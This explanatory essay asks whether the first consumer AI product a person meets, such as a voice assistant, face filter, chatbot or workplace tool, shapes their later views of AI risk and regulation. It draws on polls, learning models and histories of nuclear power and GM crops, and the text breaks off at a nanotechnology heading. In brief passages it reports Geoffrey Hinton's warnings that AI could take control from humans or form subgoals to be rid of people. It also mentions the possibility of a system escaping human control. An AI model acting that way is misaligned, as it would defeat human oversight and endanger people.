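# How the first consumer form of AI people meet shapes their later views of AI risk

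## The question and the forms in which people have met AI

People have met artificial intelligence (AI) in different products, such as voice assistants on phones, filters that age a face, chatbots, and workplace programs that rank job applicants or assign shifts. One hypothesis holds that the kind of AI product a person met first still influences, years later, what they think about the dangers of AI and whether governments should regulate it. The "first consumer form" is the kind of AI product that a person first knowingly used or was first subject to the decisions of. Workplace software counts, although employers buy it, because it is the first AI some people encounter.

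People's first encounters with AI could plausibly shape their later views of its risks, but the direction of the effect is hard to predict. Someone rejected for a job by a program may already believe that AI needs rules. Someone who knows AI as a speaker that mishears song titles may find talk of human extinction silly, or may be especially alarmed when a chatbot writes fluent essays.

### Three claims in one

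The hypothesis combines three claims, about form, order and duration. The first is that dealing with a voice assistant leaves people with different views from dealing with a chatbot or an automated manager. The second is that if two people have used filters and chatbots equally but one started with filters and the other with chatbots, their views should now differ. The third is that this difference should last for years, even after both have used a dozen other AI products.

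Any of these can be false while the others are true. If form matters and order does not, then the AI someone uses most, or used last week, shapes their opinion, and first encounters are the wrong thing to ask about. Order might matter, but its effect might fade after a month. Or an early encounter might have a permanent effect that is the same for every product, for example by making AI feel ordinary.

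### What counts as an attitude to AI risk

"Worried about AI" covers at least three separate attitudes: worry about everyday harms such as lost privacy or lost work, worry about catastrophe (mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control), and support for regulation. Polls that ask about each one separately get different results. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a US poll published in September, 53% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 34% expected more good than harm. The poll also found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

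Since 86% and 34% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of respondents must have both backed safety standards and expected AI to do more good than harm in their own lives. By the same arithmetic, at least a fifth were concerned about human survival but did not expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

Many people are also both enthusiastic and worried about AI. In a British sample, *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) found that about 77% were enthusiastic about the possible benefits of AI chatbots and about 70% were worried about their potential risks, so at least about 47% felt both. This makes some common survey questions hard to interpret. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sensibly asks separately whether AI requires regulation, but it measures views of opportunity and risk on a single seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk". People who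 feel strongly both ways can only choose the middle of that scale, where their answers look the same as those of people who don't much care.

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on machine learning, has met AI in more than one form. He relies on OpenAI's GPT-4 for everyday tasks and tends to believe it even when he should be suspicious, according to Business Today's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton says he trusts OpenAI's GPT-4 chatbot* (2025). More recently, he discussed one of his thirty-year-old algorithms with GPT, which ran experiments and replied within minutes. He likened it to having a very clever graduate student, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026).

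Yet Hinton puts the risk that AI eventually takes control from humans at 10% to 20%, according to CBS News in *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*. He has also warned that AI might, with no bad actor involved, arrive at subgoals that make it want to be rid of people, as Ma reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (2026). In the interview that Huxiu covered, he wanted developers of the most advanced AI to prove it safe before release, as drug makers must, and he thought young people who refuse to use AI because of its risks were misguided. His example shows that a person can like a chatbot, fear catastrophe and want regulation, but not how common that combination is. He also hardly met AI as a consumer, since he spent decades building neural networks (software that learns patterns from examples).

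### How AI reached the public

Voice assistants were the earliest of these forms to reach a mass market. Apple put Siri on the iPhone 4S in October 2011, and Amazon began selling the Echo, a speaker with the assistant Alexa, in November 2014. Siri and Alexa both recognise speech, match it to a request they can handle, and reply aloud.

Face filters followed. In September 2015, Snapchat introduced "lenses", which track a face through the phone's camera and redraw it live, with dog ears or a rainbow coming out of the mouth. FaceApp, released in 2017, used neural networks to change the apparent age or sex of a face in a photograph, and its ageing filter spread around the world in the summer of 2019.

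Programs that make pictures from written descriptions reached the public in 2022: OpenAI's DALL-E 2 in April, Midjourney's open test in July and Stable Diffusion in August. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Chatbots already existed, including XiaoIce, which Microsoft launched in China in 2014, but ChatGPT could attempt almost any request in writing, and its audience grew quickly.

AI did not arrive in workplaces on a single date. In the early 2010s ride-hailing companies such as Uber used software to match drivers with passengers and set fares. Over the same decade employers bought programs to screen job applicants, and since 2022 chatbots have taken over parts of the work of translators, writers and programmers. The people affected don't choose these products and may never learn that they exist, as with rejected applicants, who usually see only the rejection.

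Americans seem to view AI that makes decisions about people quite differently from AI as a tool. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of US adults have used at least one major AI tool, but fewer than one in ten would let AI make final decisions on hiring, loans or parole without human supervision. Between 45% and 54% would keep AI out of such decisions entirely. Most of these people may never have been subject to a decision made by AI, so their opinions make it somewhat plausible, but do not show, that the form in which people meet AI shapes their views of it.

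### Who uses what now

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent data on US chatbot adoption, from a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. It found that 49% of adults use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. About a quarter of adults use one daily, and 38% of employed adults use one for tasks at work. The 2026 survey asked whether people use a chatbot, while the 2024 survey asked only those who had heard at least a little about chatbots whether they had "ever used" one. The older wording also counts people who tried a chatbot once and gave up, which if anything inflates the 2024 figure, so the rise is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

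Other forms of AI are widespread too. About 35% of adults have a smart speaker, and 60% read the AI summaries at the top of search results. The forms are also becoming less distinct, since 24% now create or edit images or videos with a chatbot. Someone who starts today might first use a chatbot and an image generator on the same day.

Adoption figures vary widely depending on the question asked. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), only 16% of US adults said in February and March 2026 that they had never used or interacted with AI in the past month. This is consistent with Pew's 49% only if many people count search summaries, speakers or something else as AI. In Quinnipiac University's March poll (2026), 51% had used AI tools to research topics they were curious about, up from 37% in April 2025.

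### Who probably met what first

No survey among these asked people which form of AI they met first. Current use by age, from Gottfried and colleagues, is a rough substitute:

| Age | Use chatbots | Have a smart speaker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 66% | 33% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 41% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 36% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 24% |

What follows is inference. Americans in their thirties and forties own the most smart speakers and were adults, or nearly so, when Siri appeared, so many of them probably first met AI as a voice assistant. Among people over 65, speakers are as common as chatbots and have been on sale for longer, which suggests that they too met a voice assistant first, or had no clear first encounter. The youngest adults in the survey were three or four years old when Siri came out and 14 or 15 when ChatGPT did, so they probably grew up with assistants and face filters, whatever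 they use now. A generation whose first AI is a chatbot would consist mostly of today's children, whom the survey did not cover.

However, it matters whether people used AI knowingly. Many teenagers who used Snapchat's dog-ears filter in 2016 didn't know they were using anything called AI. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of research on public attitudes, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) wrote that the public was "for the first time, knowingly using AI-powered tools at-scale". If that is right, then for many people of all ages the first AI they recognised as such was a chatbot, even if they had used a filter or a smart speaker years earlier. A 25-year-old with that history is filter-first if any use counts, but chatbot-first if only knowing use counts. What people picture when they hear "AI" is relevant to which definition is better.

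Guesses about countries are even less certain. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China at its launch, and Baidu opened its Chinese rival, Ernie Bot, to the general public only in August 2023. By then, Chinese users had had photo-beautifying apps, smart speakers and XiaoIce for years, so they seem more likely than the American pattern would suggest to have first met AI as something other than a modern chatbot. In India, where many people came online through cheap phones, the first form could plausibly have been voice search, but that is closer to a hunch. Dreksler and colleagues note that people in China and India are often more optimistic about AI than people in the United States and Britain. This difference can't be attributed to first forms, because the countries differ in too many other ways and there is little survey data from much of the world.

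### Telling an effect from a coincidence

Four kinds of study provide evidence on the hypothesis, and they justify different kinds of conclusions. In an experiment, researchers randomly choose who gets an experience, such as a month of using a chatbot, and compare those people with the rest. Random assignment should make the groups alike in everything else, so the average difference in their later answers is the treatment effect, the change that the experience produced.

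A cross-sectional survey, which questions one sample once, can show that users and non-users differ, but not why. In June and July 2026, 54% of the people in the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a bad effect on the United States over ten years, compared with 29% of heavy users. Using AI may reassure people, or people who already disliked AI may have avoided it. The second explanation would be a selection effect, in which a difference that existed before use influenced who tried the product. There is direct evidence of some selection. When Gottfried and colleagues asked non-users of chatbots for their reasons, six in ten named lack of interest as a major one, and worries about data privacy and accuracy came next.

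The gap between users and non-users also depends on which attitude is measured. In the Annenberg survey, 71% of non-users and 63% of heavy users said the government had done too little to regulate AI. With groups of 253 and 483 people, a difference of that size could be sampling noise.

A repeated cross-section puts the same question to a new sample each time. It tracks the population but can't show who changed their mind. If half the country grew calmer and the other half grew equally more frightened, the average would stay the same. A panel questions the same people again. Annenberg questioned 1,241 people in both of its 2026 rounds and calculated the change both ways. Treated as two separate samples, the rounds showed opposition to new local data centres up by 11.8 percentage points, with an interval of 6.9 to 16.6. Following each person's answers gave a rise of 12.5 points and a narrower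 interval, 9.0 to 16.1, because comparing people with themselves removes fixed differences between them. A panel still doesn't eliminate selection, since whatever led someone to take up chatbots between rounds may also have changed their opinions.

First encounters are especially hard to study in any of the last three ways, because the form of AI someone met first is related to their age, country and income. In Pew's survey, 46% of upper-income adults had a smart speaker, against 27% of lower-income adults. If a survey found that people who first met AI through a smart speaker were calmer about it, that might only be because richer people are calmer. People may also misremember which form they met first. Answers to Annenberg's question about how often people use AI correlated at 0.66 between rounds four months apart (1 would be perfect agreement). Some of the difference reflects real changes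 in habits, but the result gives little reason to trust people's memories of which product came first a decade ago.

A direct test would randomly assign people who had never dealt with AI to different first forms, let them all go on to use the same later products, and measure the three attitudes again after several years. No study appears to have done this, or anything close to it. Dreksler and colleagues listed the lack of high-quality tracking studies among the critical gaps in the field. Researchers would also now struggle to recruit adult participants in the United States, because by February 2026 only 3% of US adults told Pew that they had heard nothing at all about AI.

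## Why a first encounter might last, and why it might fade

There is no direct test of whether a first encounter with AI matters years later, but several theories about early experience from psychology and sociology suggest conditions under which it could. Most are decades old and none was devised for AI, so applying them to chatbots and face filters takes some guesswork. They also address different questions, and a theory that explains why early opinions last doesn't help predict whether those opinions will be favourable.

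### Reasons to expect a lasting effect

People tend to hold an attitude more firmly if they formed it through direct experience. Earlier research had shown that such attitudes predict behaviour better than attitudes formed from what other people say, and Fazio and Zanna (1978), in *On the predictive validity of attitudes*, tested whether confidence explains the difference. In their first experiment, participants whose attitudes came from direct experience were more confident in them and acted more consistently with them. In the second, the researchers led some participants to believe that they held their attitudes confidently, and those participants then acted more consistently with their attitudes, however they had formed them. Confidence itself therefore seems to strengthen the link between attitudes and behaviour, and direct experience is one source of that confidence.

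By this reasoning, someone who has used a voice assistant for a month should be surer of their view of voice assistants than someone who has only read a review. But the experiments tested whether people act on their attitudes, not whether those attitudes last for years. Using a tenth AI product is also as direct an experience as using the first, so the theory gives no reason to expect first encounters to matter more. And because nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe, opinions about one come from argument, hearsay or inference. On this theory, people should hold those opinions less confidently than their opinions of AI products they have used.

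A second theory, the "impressionable years" hypothesis, is that people's political attitudes are easy to change in late adolescence and early adulthood and much harder to change afterwards. Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin tested it in 1989 with American election surveys that had questioned the same people several times between the 1950s and 1980. They found that the youngest adults' attitudes were the least stable, and that stability rose soon afterwards and then stayed high. However, later work, some of it by Krosnick, found that people become more persuadable again in old age.

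Young adults might change their minds more than older adults because more happens to them, such as leaving home, starting work and meeting new people, or because they give more weight to the same news. *Opening "Openness to Change"* used the Watergate scandal to separate these explanations, because exposure to it could be held constant across ages. The results supported the second explanation, that young people are more sensitive to new information.

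If this theory applies to AI, voice assistants should have a lasting influence on the views of Americans born between about 1986 and 1993, who were 18 to 25 when Siri appeared. ChatGPT should have a lasting influence on those born between about 1997 and 2004. However, the theory concerns people's age at an encounter, not whether it is their first. A 60-year-old's first chatbot would have less lasting influence than a 20-year-old's third, unless the late-life rise in persuadability is large.

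Sociologists have a related idea, the technology generation. In the 1920s Karl Mannheim argued that people form their natural picture of the world from the experiences of their youth and interpret everything later against it. In the 1990s the German sociologists Reinhold Sackmann and Ansgar Weymann applied this to technology by dividing Germans into generations according to the household machines and computers that were spreading when they were young. A child who grows up with talking speakers may well find talking software unremarkable for life. But this idea is about familiarity and skill, and people can be familiar with a technology and still want it regulated, as they do with cars and speed limits. Mannheim also thought a generation needed more than a shared birth year. Its members had to take part in the same events, and even then they could draw opposite conclusions. Teenagers who used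 Snapchat's filters without knowing that AI was involved hardly took part in the arrival of AI in his sense.

The "affect heuristic" helps predict whether an early experience makes people more or less worried, which these theories mostly don't. Affect is a feeling that something is good or bad, and a heuristic is a mental shortcut. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and colleagues, 2000) proposed that people asked about the risk of a technology consult their general feeling about it. If they like it, they judge its benefits to be high and its risks low. In the real world, risk and benefit should if anything rise together, because societies tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless.

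To test this, the researchers asked 213 students at the University of Oregon to rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. The students then read a short text about either the risks or the benefits of each, and rated them again. A text about nuclear power's good safety record lowered its average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61. The text did not discuss benefits, but it also raised the average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* replicated this finding in two well-powered studies, again with three technologies.

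Many people did not follow the average pattern. The texts moved the rating they were meant to move in only half of all attempts, and the other rating moved in the predicted direction in 45% of those cases, so the full pattern appeared in a little under a quarter of attempts. The link between risk and benefit ratings may also be stronger when people answer quickly. When Finucane and colleagues asked 54 Australian students to rate 23 activities and technologies, the average correlation between the two ratings across participants was −0.37 for those given about five seconds per item, but only −0.12 for those who could take as long as they wanted.

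According to this theory, someone who enjoyed their first chatbot will judge AI to be less risky without having learned anything about its risks. This is plausible for a quick answer to an online survey. But it can't be a strong rule, because many people in the British sample were both enthusiastic about chatbots and worried about them.

### How quickly ordinary learning dilutes a first impression

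The main reason to doubt that a first encounter has a lasting effect is that people keep having new experiences with AI. To see how much this matters, suppose that a person's opinion of AI is a number from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). It is the average of the scores for all their encounters with AI and one neutral starting score of 0, which counts as much as a single encounter.

Ruth's first encounter is excellent, a +1, and Carl's is terrible, a −1. Ruth's opinion is now the average of 0 and 1, which is 0.5. Carl's is −0.5, so the gap between them is 1. Both then have ten neutral encounters, each worth 0. Each opinion is now the average of twelve numbers, which is 1/12 for Ruth and −1/12 for Carl, so the gap has shrunk to 1/6, or about 0.17.

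The gap after *n* further encounters is 2/(*n* + 2). It halves after two encounters and falls to a tenth of its original size after eighteen, which is less than three weeks for someone who uses a chatbot once a day. The gap closes at the same rate whether the later encounters are good, bad or neutral, provided that Ruth and Carl have the same ones.

A worse problem for the hypothesis is that an average does not depend on the order of the numbers in it, so a terrible experience counts the same whether it comes first or eleventh. Carl's first encounter affects his opinion, but no more than it would have if it had come later.

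If people give more weight to recent experiences, first encounters fade even faster. Suppose each new encounter moves a person's opinion halfway toward the value of that encounter. Ruth and Carl again start with a gap of 1, which shrinks to 1/1,024 after ten neutral encounters. A first encounter can outlast later ones through its weight alone only if it counts for more than they do, which is one way to read the impressionable-years hypothesis.

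### Why a bad start can persist

So far the example has assumed that Carl keeps using AI after a terrible first experience, but many people wouldn't. If he gives up and Ruth continues, his opinion stays at −0.5 while hers falls to 1/12 over her ten neutral encounters. The gap is then 7/12, or about 0.58, which is three and a half times what it would have been if Carl had kept going. If both kept using AI, the first encounter would have to count for about four and a half times as much as each later one to leave a gap that large.

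*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) describes the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. People who learn from experience repeat what worked and drop what didn't. Those who overrate something therefore keep using it and discover their mistake, while those who underrate it stop and get no further evidence. Denrell and March showed that this creates a bias against alternatives that at first look worse than they are, and especially against risky and novel ones. New consumer software that works well on some days and badly on others fits that description closely.

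Avoidance also makes the order of encounters matter. Suppose that two people would each have one good encounter (+1) and one bad one (−1) if they kept using AI. The person who has the good one first keeps using AI, has the bad one and ends up at 0. The person who has the bad one first stops using AI and stays at −0.5. This difference comes entirely from the order. Only a bad first encounter can last this way, because the person stops getting new evidence, whereas a good one encourages more use and later encounters dilute its effect.

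The gap grows if the products improve. Suppose the ten later encounters are worth +0.5 each. Ruth's opinion ends at 0.5. Carl's would have risen to about 0.33 if he had continued, but he stopped, so it stays at −0.5 and the gap is back to 1. AI has improved greatly since the first voice assistants, so a person who dismissed it in 2012 could now be very wrong about what it can do.

It is hard to keep avoiding AI completely when search engines put AI summaries at the top of their results. But Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that the bias appears even if people only cut down after bad results. In the worked example, a learner tries something with a true average of zero twice, then ten more times if the average result was positive but only once more if it was negative. If the learner's estimate is the average of all the results, with no neutral starting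 value, a good start averaging +1 is expected to shrink to 1/6, but a bad start averaging −1 only to −2/3.

If the results follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1, the average final opinion of such learners is −0.141, and about 59% of them finish with a negative opinion of something that is exactly neutral. The bias arises even though every learner simply averages their results, and it grows when the results are more erratic. Even ideal Bayesian learners, who adjust correctly for how little evidence they have, are only partly protected. Denrell showed that their beliefs are right on average, but when both the results and the learners' initial expectations follow bell curves, most of them end up too pessimistic and a minority too optimistic.

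The bias eventually disappears as evidence accumulates, even for someone who gathers it slowly. If Carl has two more neutral encounters while Ruth has ten, he rises to −0.25 and the gap falls to a third. How long a bad start lasts therefore depends heavily on how completely a person avoids further encounters.

There is experimental evidence that people learn in this lopsided way. *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, by Fazio, Eiser and Shook, describes a computer game in which 88 students had to survive on a planet that contained only beans. Some beans added ten units of energy and others took ten away, and players learned which kind a bean was only if they ate it. After seeing each of 36 beans three times, they correctly classified 77% of the bad beans but only 61% of the good ones. As the game went on, they ate steadily fewer bad beans but no more good ones. *Connectionist Simulation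 of Attitude Learning*, by Eiser, Fazio and colleagues, found a similar asymmetry in a small neural network, where mistaken negative beliefs lasted longer than mistaken positive ones.

The students also judged new beans, and they gave more weight to a bean's resemblance to a bad bean than to its resemblance to a good one. If people treat AI products like this, an irritating voice assistant could put them off chatbots too. That would be a spillover, a change in attitude to one AI system that carries over to others.

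The effect may be weaker for AI than for beans. Nobody told the players what they were missing, but a person who has given up on chatbots still hears about them from colleagues, children and newspapers. If ten neutral reports from other people together counted as much as one encounter, they would move Carl from −0.5 to −0.33. Avoidance also may not be the main reason people don't use AI. Pew's non-users most often cited lack of interest, which could follow from one disappointing attempt but sounds more like never having tried it. And an employee who dislikes the software that sets their shifts can't simply stop using it.

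When avoidance happens, it makes selection effects harder to tell apart from treatment effects. Some of the pessimistic non-users in the Annenberg survey may have disliked AI from the start, while others may have become pessimistic after a bad first encounter and stopped using it. The two groups would look the same in a single survey, though only the second supports the hypothesis that first encounters matter.

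### From a private experience to a political opinion

Even if Carl dislikes chatbots for the rest of his life, he may never connect that dislike with what governments ought to do about AI. Political scientists have long noticed that people "morselize" their experiences, treating each as a separate event rather than part of a social pattern. For example, a man who loses his job may blame his manager or himself rather than the president.

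In *Contextualizing Personal Experience*, Mutz (1994) used a national survey and an analysis of news coverage from the end of Ronald Reagan's presidency to examine when people connect their own experiences to their political judgements. People's experiences influenced their ratings of Reagan's performance more strongly when they were exposed to news about unemployment. Where coverage of unemployment was heavy, people were also more inclined to judge the national situation from their own. In *Connecting the Personal and the Political*, Mutz (2012) gave the media a central role in political judgement more generally, because they help form people's picture of what is happening to everyone else.

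For AI, this suggests that a translator who loses clients to a chatbot will be more likely to want regulation if the news is full of translators losing clients. It also suggests that the date of a first encounter may matter as much as its form. When Siri came out, there was little news about the dangers of AI for its first users to connect with their experience, whereas someone who tries a chatbot today can hardly avoid such news. Without that connection, an experience may have no political effect. A field experiment in which an algorithm hired and assigned online workers found no evidence that the experience changed their support for using AI in public policy.

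People can connect their own experience to news about unemployment more easily than to the risk of an AI catastrophe. An unemployed reader can see the resemblance to other people who have lost their jobs. Using a face filter or a chatbot doesn't resemble human extinction, even on a small scale, so users need an argument to connect the two, for example that a system which can already write software might one day escape human control.

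### What the theories predict for different products

The averaging model doesn't specify what people average. They might track how pleasant AI is, in which case good experiences reduce worry through the affect heuristic. Or they might track how capable it is. A helpful chatbot is both pleasant and capable, but its capability might make a catastrophe seem more likely. A weak chatbot is unpleasant to use but suggests that AI isn't dangerous.

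The table shows the likely effect of four first encounters under each theory, compared with no encounter. "Regulation" means support for regulation, and "catastrophe" means worry about catastrophe. The entries are inferences, and those for regulation under the affect heuristic also depend on the assumption that people want rules for whatever they consider risky.

| Theory and attitude | Playful filter | Helpful chatbot | Weak chatbot | Job-displacing tool |
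| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Affect heuristic: regulation | Slightly lower | Lower | Higher | Higher |
| Affect heuristic: catastrophe | Slightly lower | Lower | Higher | Higher |
| Learning what AI can do: regulation | No change | Unclear | Unclear | Higher |
| Learning what AI can do: catastrophe | No change | Higher | Lower | Higher |
| Experience stays private: regulation | No change | No change | No change | Higher if news coverage is heavy |
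| Experience stays private: catastrophe | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Does the person then avoid AI? | Rarely | Rarely | Often | Only in part |

Two of the entries are unclear because a chatbot's capability could either raise or lower support for regulation. A very capable chatbot might seem to need rules, or it might seem too useful to restrict. One that constantly makes mistakes might seem harmless, or it might make people want quality standards.

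Chatbots are the best test of these two theories. If a good first chatbot reduces worry about catastrophe, feelings probably explain the change, and if it increases worry, people are probably drawing conclusions about what AI can do. The two effects could also cancel out, so an average effect near zero wouldn't prove that experience is irrelevant. A tool that takes someone's job is less useful for telling the theories apart because it is both unpleasant and capable, so both theories predict more worry. But it can test whether people keep personal experience separate from their wider views. If they do, people who lost work to AI would want more regulation when the news is full of such cases, but they wouldn't worry more about extinction.

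The impressionable-years hypothesis has no row of its own because it doesn't predict the direction of an effect. It predicts that any of these effects would be larger and last longer in people who were in their late teens or early twenties at the time. Avoidance should prolong the effect of a weak chatbot most, since filters give people little reason to stay away from AI and helpful chatbots give them a reason to come back. A person who tried a poor chatbot in 2023 and gave up could therefore have kept an outdated opinion for years. The affect heuristic implies that this person still finds AI unpleasant and therefore dangerous, while learning about capability implies that they still think it too stupid to be a threat.

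## What happened with nuclear power, modified crops and nanotechnology

Nobody can yet know what a person who gave up on a chatbot in 2023 will think of AI in 2050, but some older technologies have been around long enough to study whether first forms matter. Historians can reconstruct the order in which the public met different forms of nuclear energy, genetically modified (GM) products and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules). If first forms matter, the earliest products should still have some effect on people's opinions of later ones.

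### Nuclear power and the bomb

Nuclear energy seems to fit the hypothesis best. Most people learned of it in August 1945, when the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the first full-scale American nuclear power station didn't open until 1957. A power reactor can't explode like an atomic bomb, so if people fear that it could, the bomb is an obvious possible cause.

People have grim associations with nuclear technology. Slovic, Flynn and Layman, in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and the Politics of Nuclear Waste*, reported surveys in which 3,334 Americans gave their first thoughts about an underground storage site for nuclear waste. Of the 10,000 answers, more than 56% fell into two negative categories. "Dangerous" came up 539 times, "death" 306 times and "safe" 37 times. In Nevada, where the government wanted to build the site, over 90% of the people whose first image was very negative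 said they would vote against it, while more than half of those whose first image was positive said they would vote for it.

Slovic and colleagues thought that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had probably made the frightening side of nuclear imagery dominant. Yet only 232 of the 10,000 answers concerned war, weapons or the military. The bomb might affect people's feelings without coming to mind, but if so, these answers can't show it. The first image that comes to mind in a survey also may not be the first one a person ever had.

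Even before the United States had a famous reactor accident, people asked to describe a typical one gave accounts that resembled the aftermath of nuclear war. They may have been associating reactors with nuclear weapons, but an article from the American Physical Society offers a second reason. Early technical studies of reactor safety had described worst cases with tens of thousands of deaths and devastation across an area the size of Pennsylvania, and those studies got enormous publicity. People may have been repeating what they had heard about reactors.

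In *Public Opinion on Nuclear Energy and Nuclear Weapons*, Baron and Herzog found that opinions about nuclear weapons and nuclear power were related in a nationally representative US survey experiment with 904 participants. In a second, exploratory experiment with 1,003 participants, persuasive information about either technology affected opinion of the other. This is good evidence that opinions of one technology spill over to the other, but not that it matters which one people encounter first, because participants were reacting to something they had just read and the influence ran in both directions.

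### Radium came before the bomb

The bomb wasn't really the first form of nuclear technology people met either. *Images of nuclear energy*, by the historian Spencer Weart, traces the imagery back to 1901, when Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy discovered that radioactive atoms change from one element into another. Soddy soon warned that someone who could release the energy in atoms could destroy the earth, and H. G. Wells wrote of "atomic bombs" before the First World War. According to Weart, people already had a stock of images to help them make sense of the news of Hiroshima.

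By 1930, before nuclear power plants existed, about 100 patent medicines contained radium. They included tonics, pastes and suppositories that promised to cure everything from warts to baldness. These early products did not give nuclear energy a lasting reputation as a health aid. Weart argues that radiation came to seem wholly evil to many people during the 1950s, when fallout from weapons tests was drifting into their homes and some mothers worried about strontium-90 in milk. By about 1970 that fear had spread to civilian reactors.

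Weart's sources are films, newspapers, novels and speeches, which show what images were in circulation but are a poor guide to how many people took them seriously. *The two faces of nuclear energy*, an industry body's study of polls from the 1940s to the 1990s, also concluded that people add new information to lasting images of promise and peril. This claim is hard to test, though, because having both kinds of image could explain almost any change in opinion.

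### What moved opinion of nuclear power

In the 1970s, three decades after Hiroshima, American supporters of nuclear power outnumbered opponents by as much as three to one, according to Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*. The ratio was still two to one in October 1978. These polls fit badly with the idea that the bomb turned Americans against nuclear power.

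In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Supporters of building more nuclear plants had led opponents by 26 percentage points before the accident, and led by 1 point shortly after it. The lead recovered to 19 points by August, vanished for a time in the autumn and stood at 12 points in January 1980. Rosa's *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* uses later polls to show that a large majority of Americans turned against nuclear power after the much worse accident at Chernobyl in 1986. In March 1999, 60% opposed building more plants and 26% were in favour.

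Accidents don't fully explain the opposition to nuclear power. Most Americans already opposed a plant in their own community in October 1978, by 56% to 35%. Rosa also blamed the industry's broken promises of safe operation and cheap electricity, along with growing mistrust of the institutions that ran nuclear power. Slovic and colleagues likewise stressed distrust, which came from the government's decades of mishandling waste at its weapons plants. In a 1989 national survey, 68% disagreed that the Department of Energy could be trusted to disclose accidents promptly and fully. Opposition to the Nevada waste store then rose from 69% to 80% of the state's residents by 1991, too quickly for an impression left over from 1945 to explain.

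Few reactors get built, and in *How the nuclear "dread" zone handicaps public support* (2019), Axios judged that huge costs were a bigger obstacle than public fear. Fear still seems to have some effect. In *Limits to deployment of nuclear power for decarbonization*, Abdulla, Vaishnav and colleagues (2019) asked 1,226 Americans to choose a mix of power sources that would cut carbon emissions. Half saw the sources by name and half saw only their risks, according to UC San Diego's *Public's Dread of Nuclear Power Limits Its Use*. The results suggested that dread makes people want less nuclear power than its risks alone would. But dread of the word "nuclear" could come from Hiroshima, Chernobyl or a film.

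More recently, opinion has moved back towards nuclear power. In 2025, 61% of Americans favoured using nuclear energy, one point below the record (Gallup, *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.*). Opposition to a local plant exceeded support by 29 points in 2001 but by only 8 points in March 2026 (Gallup, 2026).

Age seems to matter too. Half of Americans aged 18 to 34 would favour a local nuclear plant, against 39% of those aged 55 and over (Gallup, 2026). The older group can remember Chernobyl, so this fits the idea that events in youth have a lasting effect on people's views. It is weak evidence about the effect of the bomb coming first, because most of that group were born after power stations had opened and grew up with both. The gap between men and women was much larger, with 60% of men and 31% of women in favour, although both had lived through the same events in the same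 order.

For nuclear power, the effect of people's first impression can't be cleanly separated from that of their most vivid one, because the bomb was both the earliest form that most people then alive took seriously and by far the most frightening. The effect of the most recent impression is easier to separate, because opinion shifted after accidents and shifted back as they receded into the past. Those shifts were too large for the first impression to have fixed opinion, but the bomb may still have had a weaker effect by making people readier to believe the worst after Three Mile Island.

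### Modified crops and modified medicines

Genetic engineering first reached consumers as a medicine. In 1982, American regulators approved human insulin made by modified bacteria. Large-scale planting of genetically modified crops began in 1996. The main early crops were soybeans that survive weedkiller and maize that resists insects. Farmers benefited directly, but shoppers saw little difference in the food.

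Europeans distinguished between medical and food uses of biotechnology from the start. In a 1996 Eurobarometer, an EU opinion survey, George Gaskell and colleagues asked people whether various applications were useful, risky and morally acceptable, and whether governments should encourage them. Genetic tests and medicines had much more support than GM food. Moral acceptability predicted support better than perceived risk did, so people didn't simply reject whatever they thought dangerous.

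The same pattern shows up with animals. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey of about 2,500 American adults, 57% approved of engineering animals to grow organs for human transplants, 43% to make meat more nutritious, and 21% to make aquarium fish glow. The technology is similar in all three cases, so people seem to have judged its purpose. This supports the claim that form matters, but not the claim that order matters, because medical uses came first and approval of them didn't carry over to food. However, many patients may never have thought of their insulin as genetic engineering.

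In Britain, a pleasant, voluntary and useful first product did not protect GM food from what people heard about it later. In 1996 two supermarket chains began selling a purée made from GM tomatoes, clearly labelled and cheaper than the ordinary kind. It sold well at first, but then a public controversy about GM food broke out, and by 1999 the shops had withdrawn it.

Opinion might have been different if the early modified crops had offered shoppers more, since benefits do affect purchases. In 2007 John Knight and colleagues described an experiment in which fruit stalls in New Zealand and five European countries sold fruit labelled organic, conventional or GM and "spray-free". All of it was ordinary fruit. A sizeable share of customers chose the GM label when it was the cheapest. Jayson Lusk and colleagues, who combined 25 earlier studies in 2005, also found that people valued GM food less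 than other food, but that the gap was smaller when the GM food offered them a benefit such as better nutrition.

People can buy a cheap punnet of genetically modified (GM) fruit without changing their minds about the technology. GM apples that don't brown reached American shops in 2017, but in the 20 places that Pew surveyed in 2019 and 2020, a median of 48% thought GM foods were unsafe and 13% thought they were safe. Few of those people could have bought such an apple, so the survey is weak evidence on whether better products can repair a technology's reputation. The history also doesn't let us separate the effect of a bad first crop from that of the controversy, because the dispute began within a few years of the first harvests and was more vivid and more recent than people's experience of eating the food.

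### Nanotechnology and the familiarity hypothesis

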